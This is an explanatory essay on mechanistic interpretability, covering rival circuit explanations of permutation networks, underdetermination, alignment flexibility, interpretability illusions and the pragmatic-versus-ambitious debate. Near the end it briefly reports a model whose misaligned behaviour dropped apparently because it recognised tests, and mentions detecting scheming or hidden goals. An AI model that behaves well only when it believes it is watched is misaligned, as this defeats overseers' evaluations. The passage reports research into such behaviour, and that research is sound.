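Criticism from other researchers can change the scoring rules. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* retested the Mary and John circuit and two others. Mueller and colleagues cited these retests when they designed MIB, and they fixed the second text for every example so that all entrants would explain the same contrast. A 2024 study by uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, cited in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, criticised the Mary and John circuit itself, showing that it can fail systematically on ordinary inputs.

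It is hard to know how often published explanations get this kind of scrutiny. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, examined ten papers on AI alignment and found none that cited an independent replication, outside audit or external test of its central claim. Only two of the papers were about mechanistic interpretability, and one person classified all ten. The count also misses later criticism, because a paper can seldom cite a replication of a result it is the first to report. The Mary and John circuit, for example, was retested about two years after the original paper.

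## Rival explanations of the same network

In 2023, two teams published different explanations of how the same kind of small network performed the same task. A third team later found structure in these networks that both earlier teams had missed. The dispute can be described in full because the networks are tiny and the task is pure mathematics.

### The task

A shuffle, or permutation, rearranges five objects among five places. There are 120 possible shuffles, including the one that leaves every object where it is. The network receives two shuffles and has to name the single shuffle that has the same effect as doing one and then the other. Mathematicians call combining shuffles in this way multiplication. They call the 120 shuffles a group because multiplying any two gives one of the 120, and every shuffle can be undone.

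*Grokking as a Subspace Search* (2026), which still uses this task, trains networks on a random 40% of the 14,400 pairs of shuffles and tests them on the other 8,640. The test pairs are new combinations of the same shuffles, so a network can get them right only by learning how shuffles combine. These networks typically memorise the training pairs first and learn to solve the test pairs much later, a pattern known as grokking.

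The network has one hidden layer. Each neuron in it adds a number that depends on one input shuffle to a number that depends on the other, then outputs the total, or zero if the total is negative (ReLU). This output raises or lowers the scores of the 120 possible answers. To explain the network, researchers have to identify these numbers and show why the right answer gets the highest score.

### Matrices or cosets

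Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that the network multiplies matrices, which are grids of numbers. Any shuffle can be written as a 5 × 5 grid with a single 1 in each row and column, showing which place each object leaves and which it reaches. Multiplying the grids for two shuffles gives the grid for the combined shuffle. The numbers on the grid's main diagonal add up to its trace, which here counts the objects that stay where they are. The proposed algorithm has three steps:

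1. Turn the input shuffles *a* and *b* into matrices.
2. Multiply them to get the matrix for the combined shuffle *ab*.
3. For each possible answer *c*, multiply the result by the matrix that undoes *c*, and use the trace as the score for *c*.

If *c* is right, undoing it returns all five objects to their places and the trace is 5. If *c* is wrong, at most three objects return, so its score is lower. The networks usually use smaller matrices. One is a 4 × 4 version of the grid, whose trace is one less than the full grid's, and the other is a single number, +1 or −1, which records whether a shuffle takes an even or an odd number of swaps.

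Chughtai and colleagues had several kinds of evidence for this. The numbers that their main network stored for the 120 shuffles could have varied in 120 independent ways but varied in only 17, one for each entry of the 4 × 4 matrix and one for the even-or-odd number. Two patterns, the traces of these two matrices, accounted for 84.8% of the variation in the network's scores, and removing the rest cut the loss on test pairs by 70%. When they removed the part of the hidden layer that matched the 4 × 4 matrix for *ab*, the loss rose from about 0.000002 to 7.55, which is worse than the loss of about 4.8 from guessing at random.

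In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) recreated the same set-up and reached a different conclusion. Sorting the 120 shuffles by where they move the object in place 5 gives five sets of 24, and each set is an example of a coset. Stander and colleagues found that, before the network cut off negative totals, nearly every neuron received only a few different values, and shuffles in the same coset produced the same value.

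In the worked example, a neuron detects whether the combined shuffle moves the object in place 5 to place 1. The object may pass through any of the five places on the way.

| Place in between | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number from the earlier shuffle, if it moves the object in place 5 here | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Number from the later shuffle, if it moves the object here to place 1 | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 |

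If the earlier shuffle moves the object from place 5 to place 2 and the later one moves it from place 2 to place 1, the total is −2 + 2 = 0 and the neuron outputs zero. If the later shuffle instead fills place 1 from place 4, the total is −4. ReLU turns this into zero as well, so the network needs another neuron with the signs reversed, which outputs 4. Both neurons output zero only when the object in place 5 ends up in place 1. If either is active, that move did not happen, and the network can rule out every answer that includes it. There are 25 possible moves from one place to another, so with enough of these neurons the network can identify the right answer by elimination.

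Both teams agreed that some neurons track whether a shuffle is odd or even, but their accounts otherwise differ. One describes matrix multiplication followed by a trace, and the other describes a process of elimination without matrix multiplication. Stander and colleagues say they needed extensive effort to understand why the two interpretations diverged, and they conclude that it is very hard to be confident about an explanation even in a setting this simple.

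### What both accounts had missed

Wu and colleagues found both of the reported properties in every network they examined. A neuron's inputs were built from the entries of one kind of matrix and were constant on cosets. The two teams' observations were therefore compatible, but neither team had fully explained how the neurons work together to produce the answer.

The matrix account doesn't explain how neurons multiply matrices when they can only add numbers and cut off negative totals. The coset account doesn't determine which numbers the network should use, since many choices cancel in the right cases. If the chosen numbers also nearly cancel in the wrong cases, the neuron hardly distinguishes the two and the network will perform badly. The coset account also leaves out how strongly each neuron should affect each answer, as well as the bias, a fixed amount that the network adds to each answer's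 score. Wu and colleagues found that the bias was large.

The missing structure involves a small set of arrows. For five objects, these are five evenly spaced arrows in four-dimensional space. For four objects, they would point to the corners of a tetrahedron. The 4 × 4 matrix for a shuffle rearranges the arrows just as the shuffle rearranges the objects. Measuring how far each arrow extends along a fixed direction gives five numbers that add up to zero, such as the 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 in the coset example. The circuit has a neuron for each of the 25 pairs of arrows. Each neuron compares two of the five numbers, and all 25 neurons use the same direction.

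This shows why the right answer scores highest. Each neuron, when active, lowers the scores of the answers that include its move. The neurons for the right answer's five moves are all inactive, so its score is not lowered. A wrong answer always includes a move whose neuron is active. For example, an answer that mixes up the objects that passed through places 1 and 2 loses 4 − 2 = 2 points, and one that mixes up the objects that passed through places 1 and 5 loses 8. Neurons with reversed signs are no longer needed, because the differences for a wrong answer add up to zero, so any negative difference comes with a positive one.

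How many points a wrong answer loses depends only on how it differs from the right one, not on which two shuffles the network received. The right answer therefore leads by the same amount for all 14,400 pairs.

The arrows also explain a result that had puzzled Chughtai and colleagues. They trained 50 networks and expected them to learn small matrices, which are simpler, more often. But the networks learned one of this group's two kinds of 4 × 4 matrix much more often than the other. Wu and colleagues point out that the common kind needs only five arrows, and so 25 neurons, while the rare kind needs at least ten arrows and 100 neurons. How often the networks learned each kind follows the number of arrows, not the size of the matrix. Researchers already knew about the puzzle, so this isn't a new prediction, but nobody designed the arrows to solve it.

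### Testing the accounts with proofs

Wu and colleagues then turned the explanations into compact proofs. Their verifier builds an ideal network that follows the explanation exactly, and calculates how far the right answer's score is ahead of the others. It then calculates how far the real network's scores could be from the ideal ones. Wherever the lead is larger than this possible error, the real network must be right. Under their own explanation, the lead is the same for every input pair, so the verifier has to run the ideal network only once.

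They trained 100 networks on the five-object task. Checking every pair took 2.20 seconds on average and gave the exact accuracy, which averaged 100%. The verifier based on their account took 0.75 seconds and guaranteed 50.4% accuracy on average. The verifier based on cosets guaranteed 0% for every network.

The guarantee averaged 50.4%, but it was close to 100% for about half of the networks and 0% for most of the others. Wu and colleagues inspected the failures and found that many of these networks departed from the account, either because their neurons did not all use the same direction or because some pairs of arrows had no neuron. Among the 55 networks with neither departure, the average guarantee was 91.7%, so the other 45 contributed almost nothing to the overall average.

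Excluding the failures after seeing the results seems fair here because both departures can be checked in a network's weights without running the proof, though such exclusions can make an explanation look better than it is. The networks whose neurons used different directions also tended to have higher losses and larger weights, which suggests that training may have got stuck on a worse solution. But the 91.7% figure covers only the networks to which the explanation applies, which are 55% of the total.

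The coset account's score of 0% is harder to interpret. A verifier has to assume the worst about anything an explanation leaves unspecified, and this one leaves a lot unspecified. In Wu and colleagues' example network, the right answer had a lead in the idealized version, but the possible error was larger than that lead for every pair. Training networks without a bias did not help. Wu and colleagues still warn that a poor bound is only weak evidence against an explanation. The coset account includes correct observations and explains part of the networks' performance, and some of the proof's worst-case assumptions may have been harsher than necessary.

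### Interventions that a wrong explanation would pass

Stander and colleagues had tested the coset account by altering their networks, and got the results they expected. Wu and colleagues made the same alterations to networks that add numbers modulo 53. These networks can't be using the coset algorithm, because 53 is prime and the numbers can't be sorted into suitable cosets. The table gives average accuracy over 128 runs of each kind.

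| Change to the network | Five-object shuffles | 53-hour clock |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Exchange the numbers stored for the two inputs | 1% | 3.85% |
| Reverse the sign of one input's numbers | 0% | 0% |
| Reverse the signs of both inputs' numbers | 100% | 99.69% |
| Make negative totals positive instead of cutting them off | 100% | 99.88% |

The last change, which made negative totals positive, sharply reduced the loss because it doubled the signal. ReLU(*t*) = (*t* + |*t*|)/2, and Wu and colleagues show that in their circuit the *t* terms cancel out when the neurons are added together, so replacing ReLU(*t*) with |*t*| only doubles the result. Doubling the signal reduces the loss of any network that is already nearly always right. The fall in loss is therefore not good evidence for cosets, even though a neuron that detects whether its total is zero should also work better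 when it no longer treats negative totals as zero.

Failing the interventions would have been strong evidence against the coset account, but passing them is much weaker evidence for it, because a network with a different algorithm passes them too. With compact proofs, a good bound is strong evidence for an explanation, while a poor bound is much weaker evidence against it. Researchers can therefore learn more by using both methods than by using either alone. But an explanation that passes the interventions and gets a poor bound, as the coset account did, remains in doubt until someone looks for what it has left out.

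### Thousands of explanations for one tiny network

A better explanation of the shuffling networks could be found, but in other cases several incompatible explanations may fit all the available evidence equally well. Philosophers call this underdetermination. Méloux, Portet and colleagues looked for such cases in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) by listing every candidate explanation of networks small enough to search.

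The main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each. It computes "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. One algorithm for this checks that at least one input is true and that they aren't both true. Another checks whether only the first input is true or only the second is.

The researchers first found every part of the network that could do the task perfectly by itself, then asked which logical operation each neuron in it might be performing. There were 85 such circuits, with an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each, or 45,543 in total. The researchers then started from just two algorithms and looked for places in the network that matched them under interchange interventions. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

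A neuron can be interpreted as computing different logical functions, depending on which outputs we count as "true". Suppose a neuron outputs 0 when both inputs are false, 1 when one is true, and 2 when both are true. It computes "or" if we count any output above 0.5 as "true", and "and" if we set the cut-off at 1.5. An interpretation is allowed as long as the later neurons can be labelled consistently with it, and each additional neuron with more than one possible label can multiply the number of interpretations.

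As the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations per network rose from 38 to 910,000 in the search that began with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 in the search that began with algorithms. No network had exactly one interpretation in the first search. Networks that had to compute several functions at once had fewer explanations, although there was no clear further drop beyond four functions. Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

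These counts somewhat overstate the problem. Méloux and colleagues treat two explanations as incompatible if they place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. But a network can contain two parts that are each able to do the task, like the two redundant heads in the discussion of completeness, and both are then sufficient. The explanations conflict only if someone claims that one part is *the* mechanism. The circuit search also required only a perfect match in outputs, so a circuit with a superfluous neuron could count as a separate explanation. Wang and colleagues' tests for completeness and minimality might have eliminated many of the 85 circuits.

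The 159 matches are more troubling because they passed a causal test of the network's internal states. But passing every test the researchers applied is a weaker result than fitting all the available evidence. Every weight in this network is known, so researchers seem to need a reason to prefer some tests over others rather than more data.

### Alignments that make any algorithm fit

That causal test depends on an alignment, which in its original form assigns each of the algorithm's variables its own group of neurons. Because networks often spread a concept over many neurons, researchers now usually transform a layer's activations, make the swap, and then reverse the transformation. The transformation is almost always linear, though the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require it to be. Roughly, a linear transformation can rotate and stretch the space of activations but can't bend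 it.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that the test becomes trivial without such a limit. If any reversible transformation is allowed, any algorithm can be aligned perfectly with any network that meets some fairly weak conditions. For example, different inputs must produce different activations in the hidden layers, and every possible output must be reachable from some activation.

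The conditions suggest why this happens. If every input produces a different activation, the activation contains enough information to recover the input. A complicated enough transformation can then recover the input, carry out the algorithm itself, and put the results wherever the researcher wants to make the swap. After the swap, it only has to produce an activation that leads to the output the algorithm predicts. In the earlier example of a network that adds three digits, an alignment could do a mild version of this by translating separate copies of 4 and 5 into 9, thus doing the addition for the network.

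Sutter and colleagues also show that researchers can find such alignments in practice. On the Mary and John task, they got a score of 100% with language models whose weights were random, although these models can't do the task. They also repeated earlier experiments with a network that compares pairs of objects. Originally, the first layer was easier to match with the algorithm than the later ones, but this difference disappeared when they allowed more flexible transformations. A claim about *where* a network computes something can therefore depend on the kind of alignment researchers allow.

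The theorem doesn't apply if only linear transformations are allowed. But there is growing evidence that networks encode some concepts non-linearly, and a linear alignment would miss those. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma, and say there is no principled way to trade an alignment's complexity against its accuracy. The alignment's simplicity matters even when the algorithm is fixed, because a short algorithm with a very complicated alignment isn't a simple explanation.

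They also found, somewhat encouragingly, that they needed simpler transformations to reach a perfect score as training went on. Training therefore seems to produce something that researchers can find with a simple alignment, and the alignment's complexity provides information that the score alone does not. Researchers can also run the same search on an untrained copy of the network. If they find an equally good alignment there, the score is no evidence that the trained network has learned the algorithm.

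### When different circuits may be the same mechanism

Two circuits can share few connections and still describe the same mechanism. In language models that copy repeated sequences, *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* found different circuits for rare and common tokens, but no reliable evidence that the models handled the two kinds of token differently. The paper calls this "phantom specialization".

The way researchers search for circuits can produce such differences. The algorithm in this study removes a connection whenever doing so barely changes the output. Suppose a network has two connections, P and Q, either of which is enough on its own. The algorithm will remove whichever it tries first and keep the other, so the circuit it finds depends on the order of the search. Slightly different examples can change many of these choices, which may be why repeated searches on the same group of tokens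 also gave different circuits.

The study covered five models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. For each model, the researchers searched three times on each of four groups of tokens, from rare to common, and three times on a mixture, for a total of 75 circuits. They repeated the main comparisons on a second task, making a verb agree with its subject. The circuits again differed in structure but worked across groups, and the connections that most groups shared recovered nearly all of the accuracy.

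Whether researchers notice rival circuits depends on how they test them. Many studies keep all the outgoing connections of any component that appears in the circuit, including those the search had removed. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, this made circuits look up to 85 percentage points more accurate than keeping only the selected connections did, and hid that very different sets of connections do the same job.

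These results suggest that other networks besides the tiny ones Méloux and colleagues studied can have many valid circuits, but they also make this less alarming. If circuits are interchangeable in every test, calling them rivals may overstate the importance of which connections a search happened to keep. Some of the 85 circuits for "exclusive or" could be interchangeable in this way too.

The title's claim of "one mechanism" is still stronger than the evidence supports. The study did not look for specialisation at particular positions in the text or among the features inside a component, and two circuits could be the same at one level of detail but different at another. The paper cites 2026 work by Franco and colleagues, who found that one attention head in the Mary and John task can carry quite different signals for different sentence templates while playing the same general role.

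### What to do when several explanations remain

Researchers can narrow down the explanations by adding criteria. The simplest option is to choose the smallest circuit, but Méloux and colleagues report that neither simplicity nor sparsity singled out one explanation in their experiments. They also doubt that one extra neuron is reason enough to reject an entirely different account. They think a more promising criterion is that an explanation must account for all of a network's states and give causal grounds for whatever it leaves out. The compact proofs for the shuffling networks had a similar effect, since Wu and colleagues tried and failed to get useful bounds for some networks and so discovered that they did not understand them.

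However, an added criterion needs its own justification. Allowing only linear alignments rules out many candidate explanations, but this helps only if networks store the relevant information linearly. If they don't, the criterion leaves a single explanation but excludes the correct one.

Another response is to accept several explanations. Physicists accept both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions. Méloux and colleagues note that someone who wants only to predict or control a network may not need a unique explanation. They mention a dispute about whether a popular method for finding alignments misrepresents a network by activating pathways that are normally dormant. Defenders of the method replied, among other things, that its explanations still succeed at prediction and control.

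This works as long as the explanations agree about whatever the user wants to know. The two formulations of mechanics always agree, but two circuits for "exclusive or" might not. Suppose an engineer wants to stop a network from computing the function and disables a neuron in one of the circuits. If another circuit doesn't use that neuron, the network may keep giving the right answers. Each explanation correctly describes a circuit that is sufficient for the task, but the engineer needs to know which parts of the network are necessary.

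Joshi and colleagues recommend claiming only what the surviving explanations have in common. They call a quantity identifiable if it has the same value under all the hypotheses that the evidence can't tell apart. In the example with connections P and Q, researchers could say that the network needs at least one of the two, but not that P is part of *the* circuit.

The class also depends on what researchers can do to the network. Joshi and colleagues compare this to two iron filings, one of which is magnetised. The filings look and weigh the same, but a magnet would distinguish them. Similarly, a new kind of intervention can distinguish two explanations that earlier tests could not, so researchers who claim underdetermination should state which tests they assume.

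*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* suggests a practical version of this approach in which researchers search repeatedly and keep only the connections that appear in most runs. This can fail if several connections can substitute for one another. If any one of three connections is sufficient, three searches might each keep a different one, and the combined circuit would contain none of them. This doesn't seem to have been a serious problem in this study, because the shared connections worked well by themselves in the four larger models.

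The part that the explanations share may also be too small to be useful. The thousands of interpretations of the "exclusive or" network might have little in common except that the network computes "exclusive or", which everyone knew at the start. For the shuffling networks, keeping only what the two accounts shared would have left little more than the neurons that track odd and even shuffles. Wu and colleagues instead kept both sets of observations and proved that the numbers a neuron receives from one input can come from a set of arrows exactly when they have both properties that the earlier teams had reported separately.

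## Whether disputes come from evidence or from weightings

When two researchers prefer different explanations of a network, it helps to ask whether they would still disagree if both accepted all the same data, and if so, over what. There are four main answers:

- The facts: they would agree once they shared the data, because at present they believe different things about the network or about a method.
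- The meaning of a criterion: they accept the same measurements, but "faithful" or "simple" means something different to each of them.
- The weight of a criterion: they mean the same things, but would give up different amounts of one for another.
- The aim of the research: they want explanations for different purposes.

Ward's *Disagreement and Values in Science* divides disagreements about the criteria themselves into three kinds. Scientists can disagree about which criteria to include, how to weight them, or how to interpret them. The list above treats inclusion as a matter of weight, because leaving a criterion out is the same as giving it no weight. It also adds disagreements about facts and about aims. Ward points out that scientists often don't realise what they are disagreeing about.

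### Two explanations and two researchers

Suppose explanation A scores 0.95 for faithfulness and 0.40 for simplicity, while explanation B scores 0.80 and 0.70. If *w* is the share of the weight that goes to faithfulness and the rest goes to simplicity, then A's lead over B is

0.15*w* − 0.30(1 − *w*) = 0.45*w* − 0.30,

which is positive only if *w* is more than two thirds. A researcher who gives faithfulness 0.6 of the weight therefore prefers B, and one who gives it 0.8 prefers A. Then a new test cuts A's faithfulness to 0.83.

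| Weight on faithfulness | A before the test | A after the test | B | Choice before | Choice after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.76 | B | B |
| 0.8 | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.78 | A | B |

Both researchers now choose B, although neither has changed their weights. Only someone who gave faithfulness more than about 0.91 of the weight would choose A. Evidence can therefore end a disagreement that came from weights, so researchers don't have to settle their weights before running more tests.

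Here, however, evidence about A's faithfulness can lead the researchers to agree on B but not on A. Even if a test showed that A was perfectly faithful, the first researcher would score it 0.76, the same as B. That researcher would prefer A only if someone simplified A or found a fault in B.

The same two numbers can also come from other kinds of dispute. Suppose both researchers give faithfulness 0.8 of the weight, but one believes A's score is 0.95 and the other believes it is 0.83. If one tested A on 50 sentences and the other on 5,000, they disagree about a fact, and testing more sentences would settle it. If one measured the score gap and the other measured next-token probabilities, both numbers may be right, and they disagree about what "faithful" means. The researchers might also want explanations for different purposes, such as predicting a model's failures and teaching students how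 networks work. They could then agree that A is better for one purpose and B for the other.

Disputes about evidence and disputes about weightings can overlap, because people often have reasons for their weights. Someone might give faithfulness 80% of the weight because they think small errors in an explanation usually hide larger ones, which is a claim about networks that could be false.

### Does the network use a direction that controls it?

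Researchers who patch activations can replace a whole activation or only the part along one direction. Distributed alignment search (2023) looks for a direction along which patching changes the output as a hypothesis predicts. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023), Makelov, Lange and Nanda argued that a direction can pass this test even if the network doesn't normally use it.

Their smallest example is a network that copies its input. It turns *x* into three numbers, (*x*, 0, *x*), and outputs 0 times the first, plus 2 times the second, plus the third. The first number has no effect on the output. The second could have an effect but is always 0, so the output comes entirely from the third.

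A researcher could run the network on 1 and patch in values from a run on 5. Replacing the third number gives (1, 0, 5) and an output of 5, as expected. Patching along the direction that mixes the first two numbers equally gives (3, 2, 1), and the output is again 5, because 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This patch uses a difference in the first number, which has no effect on the output, to change the second number, which is normally 0. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion.

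They found a similar case in GPT-2 small. They searched for directions that record which name comes first in the Mary and John sentences, then patched between sentences with the names in opposite orders. A successful patch makes the model prefer the giver's name. One direction was inside the MLP of layer 8, which contributes little to the task according to Wang and colleagues' circuit study. The other was in the residual stream just after that layer. For each direction, they also removed the part that later computation ignores. (For the residual stream, they counted only what the three main Name Mover heads ignore.)

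| What they patched | Fall in the score gap | Predictions flipped |
|---|---|---|
| The MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The MLP direction without the ignored part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole MLP activation | −8% | 0% |
| The residual-stream direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The residual-stream direction without the ignored part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| The whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

If the network really uses a direction, removing the part of that direction that cannot affect the output should make little difference. Removing it made little difference in the residual stream, but eliminated most of the direction's effect in the MLP.

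Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, defend the search method, which several of them helped develop. (This is a different Wu from the one who led the work on shuffling networks.) They agree that such directions will be common but regard them as facts about how networks represent information, not as illusions. When they repeated the GPT-2 experiment, they flipped about 70% of predictions by intervening on the residual stream and 4% by intervening on the MLP, close to the original results. The two teams also commented on each other's drafts, so their disagreement probably doesn't come from one side misreading the data.

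Wu and colleagues disagree with Makelov and colleagues about whether the test for illusions works. They apply it to the third number in the copying network, which Makelov and colleagues consider the faithful direction. The part of that direction that affects the output is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with this part alone gives 1.8 instead of 5, so the test seems to reject a good direction.

This result depends on leaving the shortened direction at a length below 1. Makelov and colleagues define patching for directions of length 1, and rescaling the shortened direction to that length gives (1, 1.6, 1.8) and an output of 5. According to a footnote in the reply, rescaling makes the failure worse, but the arithmetic shows the opposite. The objection still has some force, because the shortened and mixed directions both fail without rescaling and both pass with it, so the test can't distinguish them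 in this network. GPT-2 small's MLP passes on 768 numbers instead of one, so a rescaled direction could fail there.

The teams also disagree about how to measure success. Wu and colleagues count flipped predictions and take a rate of 4% to mean that the search found nothing relevant. Makelov and colleagues prefer to measure the fall in the score gap, and they think 46.7% is a lot for one component because three like it would flip the answer. Wu and colleagues point out that a model could go from 50.5% to 50.25% confidence, losing about half of its score gap, and still give the same answer. That is possible, but GPT-2 small is usually much more confident. If its odds for the recipient start at 33 to 1, a 46.7% fall in the gap lowers them to about 6.5 to 1.

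The underlying question is what it means for a network to use a direction. One description of the copying network is that it passes on *x* once, through the third number. Another is that it computes *x* − *x* + *x*, where the paths through the first two numbers cancel. Patching along the mixed direction changes only one of the cancelling paths. Both teams accept the mathematics. Wu and colleagues consider both descriptions correct. Makelov and colleagues admit that their distinction is artificial in this network and that the true explanation of any network is hard to define.

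For GPT-2 small, they still think the MLP is more likely to play no real part than to contain two strong signals that cancel. One reason is that they found an even more effective direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random ones. This seems to be their best argument, because a direction that exists without any training in the MLP is weak evidence about what that MLP learned. They also argue that features which almost exactly cancel are probably rare, and that explanations which mix heads and MLPs are less parsimonious.

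The two teams nearly agree on the data, but they would still disagree about what "faithful" means even if they agreed on it fully. Wu and colleagues judge an explanation by whether changing a variable has the predicted effect. Makelov and colleagues also want the variable to play that role when nobody is intervening, and they use parsimony to choose between two descriptions that fit. How often trained networks contain cancelling features is a factual question that researchers can investigate without first agreeing on what "faithful" means.

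In practice the two teams disagree less than the word "illusion" suggests. Wu and colleagues conclude from their own results that the MLP carries hardly any information about which name comes first, so neither team would add it to the circuit for that purpose. Makelov and colleagues still recommend using the search method in the residual stream, where all the information at a position has to pass, and checking its results in other ways.

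A second experiment led to a more ordinary factual dispute. Makelov and colleagues also found directions that change which city a model names as a landmark's location, but they fitted each direction to a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues suspect that these directions would fail on any other pair. Researchers could check this by testing the directions on new facts.

### Pragmatic and ambitious interpretability

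Nanda also took part in a larger dispute about how researchers should judge interpretability as a whole. Google DeepMind's post *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025, explains why the team he leads stopped trying to fully reverse-engineer networks. The team now starts from a goal related to making artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people) turn out well. It then chooses a "proxy task" that researchers can test on today's models, and tries the simplest methods first. Nanda made the same case in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, the day after the post came out.

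Its main example concerns Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose rate of misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's tests had fallen to 0%, apparently because the model had become better at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted an activation pattern associated with being tested, the rate rose to about 8%. They did this with only a very incomplete understanding of the model. The pattern came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better.

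A few days later, Leo Gao of OpenAI defended the older goal of fully understanding how networks work. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (Gao, 2025) compares pragmatic methods to fixing broken software by changing settings until it runs. The fix may last, but nobody knows when it will fail. Gao argues that full understanding would help researchers distinguish between hypotheses that predict the same behaviour, such as that a model is honest or that it is scheming, and would be more likely to apply to future AI systems that differ from present ones.

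Gao also rejects the idea that ambitious research lacks ways to measure progress. Researchers can test whether a description of a feature is accurate enough to replace the feature itself, or whether a circuit survives causal scrubbing. Every method currently scores zero on the strongest tests they can devise, which leaves room to improve. As evidence of progress, Gao cites circuits in weight-sparse models, which need about half a dozen neurons and attention channels for behaviours roughly as complex as the Mary and John task. Wang and colleagues' circuit for that task has 26 whole heads, each with 64 channels. Gao concedes that the comparison is awkward because the sparse models are new models built to be interpretable.

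The table applies the four-way test to this dispute.

| Question | Google DeepMind | Gao | Kind of disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can people come close to fully understanding large networks? | It still looks far out of reach | It may be impossible, but the payoff justifies a large bet | Facts |
| What counts as progress? | Success on a task that someone can state without using interpretability concepts | Simple circuits that pass stricter and stricter tests | Meaning |
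| How good is partial understanding? | Often good enough to solve the problem | It may fail without warning | Weight, and partly facts |
| What is the research for? | Making AGI go well | Safe AI, including kinds that don't exist yet | Mostly shared |

Researchers on both the "pragmatic" and "ambitious" sides mainly want to make AI safe, although the labels suggest different aims. Google DeepMind accepts that some researchers should pursue complete reverse-engineering, and Gao accepts that current measures have flaws. In a comment on Gao's post, one critic of the ambitious goal said the two of them might not disagree much about what to do. The largest disagreement seems to be a factual one about what research can achieve and how soon. Google DeepMind's team wants its work to be useful within about ten years and focuses particularly on the possibility that AGI will arrive in two to five years.

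That question is hard to settle because it concerns the future. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Christopher Potts, who also worked on the reply to Makelov and colleagues, argues that networks should be easier to understand than living things because they are closed, deterministic systems that people built. He adds that biologists are not discouraged by their harder problem. But access to every part of a network doesn't make it small enough to understand. The critic who commented on Gao's post argues that AI systems take in much of the detail of the world, more than any person could hold in mind. Even the answer to one narrow question might depend on that detail, since someone would have to show that nothing elsewhere in the network overturns it.

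Results from 2026 haven't settled the question. ARC's difficulties with a 432-parameter network suggest that even tiny networks are very hard to understand fully. Bushnaq and colleagues' decomposition covers a far larger model, but with some loss of accuracy. A replication suggests that the circuits in weight-sparse models are unfaithful. If so, part of the progress Gao describes is in simplicity more than in faithfulness.

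Another commenter on Gao's post, who supports ambitious research, thought the two sides might agree about the merits of today's methods but mean different things by "promising". This commenter calls a method promising if it could lead somewhere after ten years of work, perhaps with a lot of help from AI. Someone who expects results in two years could agree about the method's merits and still not call it promising.

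Two commenters on Google DeepMind's post, Richard and Rohin, had a related disagreement. Richard argued that research has to aim at something principled to be reliably beneficial. Rohin replied that practical safety work can backfire but substantially reduces risk on average, and suggested two possible reasons they disagreed. They might estimate the average effect differently, which would be a factual disagreement. Or Richard might object to actions that could backfire even when their average effect is good, which would be a disagreement about how to make decisions under risk. Better estimates could resolve the first disagreement but not the second, which is closer to a difference in weights.

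*The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a later critique, objects that the pragmatic approach keeps the tools of interpretability but judges them by a chosen metric, which then replaces understanding as the goal. Google DeepMind's post already addresses part of this objection. It says that researchers can overfit to a proxy task, and it recommends some tasks that test understanding directly, such as finding a goal that other researchers have hidden in a model. These tasks answer the objection only if they are well chosen. For example, a lie detector could score perfectly on a test in which models openly announce that they are lying, yet miss every real deception.

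The pragmatic approach also doesn't remove the need for faithfulness. In the Sonnet example, the subtracted pattern might have been partly related to misbehaviour as well as to being tested, in which case the intervention would have caused some of the misaligned behaviour it seemed to reveal. Google DeepMind's team doesn't think this happened, but lists it as something to check. Makelov and colleagues had raised the same kind of worry about GPT-2 small, where an intervention produced the expected behaviour by a route the model didn't normally use. The route may not matter to researchers who only want to change a model's behaviour, but it matters to those who want to know how the model would have behaved without the intervention.

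### Are the criteria values?

Whether evidence could settle a difference in weights depends partly on what kind of thing the criteria are. John Norton, who objects to calling them "values", regards them as fallible guides to what the evidence supports. On this view, preferring a simple explanation is reasonable only when there are grounds to expect a simple mechanism, as there were for the weight-sparse networks. A weight is then something like an estimate of how reliable a criterion is, and two researchers with different weights can't both be right.

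Evidence works well for settling disputes about simplicity when researchers use simplicity as a sign of truth. But they also want explanations that are short enough to think with, and no evidence about the network could show how much accuracy they should give up for brevity.

The philosopher Helen Longino, whose view is further from Norton's, argues that other lists of criteria are as defensible as Kuhn's, and that the choice between lists can reflect wider social and political commitments. Her list has novelty instead of consistency with accepted theories. It also replaces simplicity with ontological heterogeneity, a preference for theories that recognise many different kinds of things. According to Ward, one of Longino's examples is that a preference for simplicity in economics helps support oppressive family structures, presumably because a model that treats a household as a single decision-maker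 leaves out conflicts within it.

Applied to networks, Longino's list would favour an account in which GPT-2 small handles different sentence templates in different ways over one in which it uses a single algorithm for all of them. This is a useful warning for researchers who expect to find one mechanism. But they can test whether the model treats the templates differently, so here the preference is at most a starting point. A criterion can also serve somebody's interests without being a poor guide to the truth.

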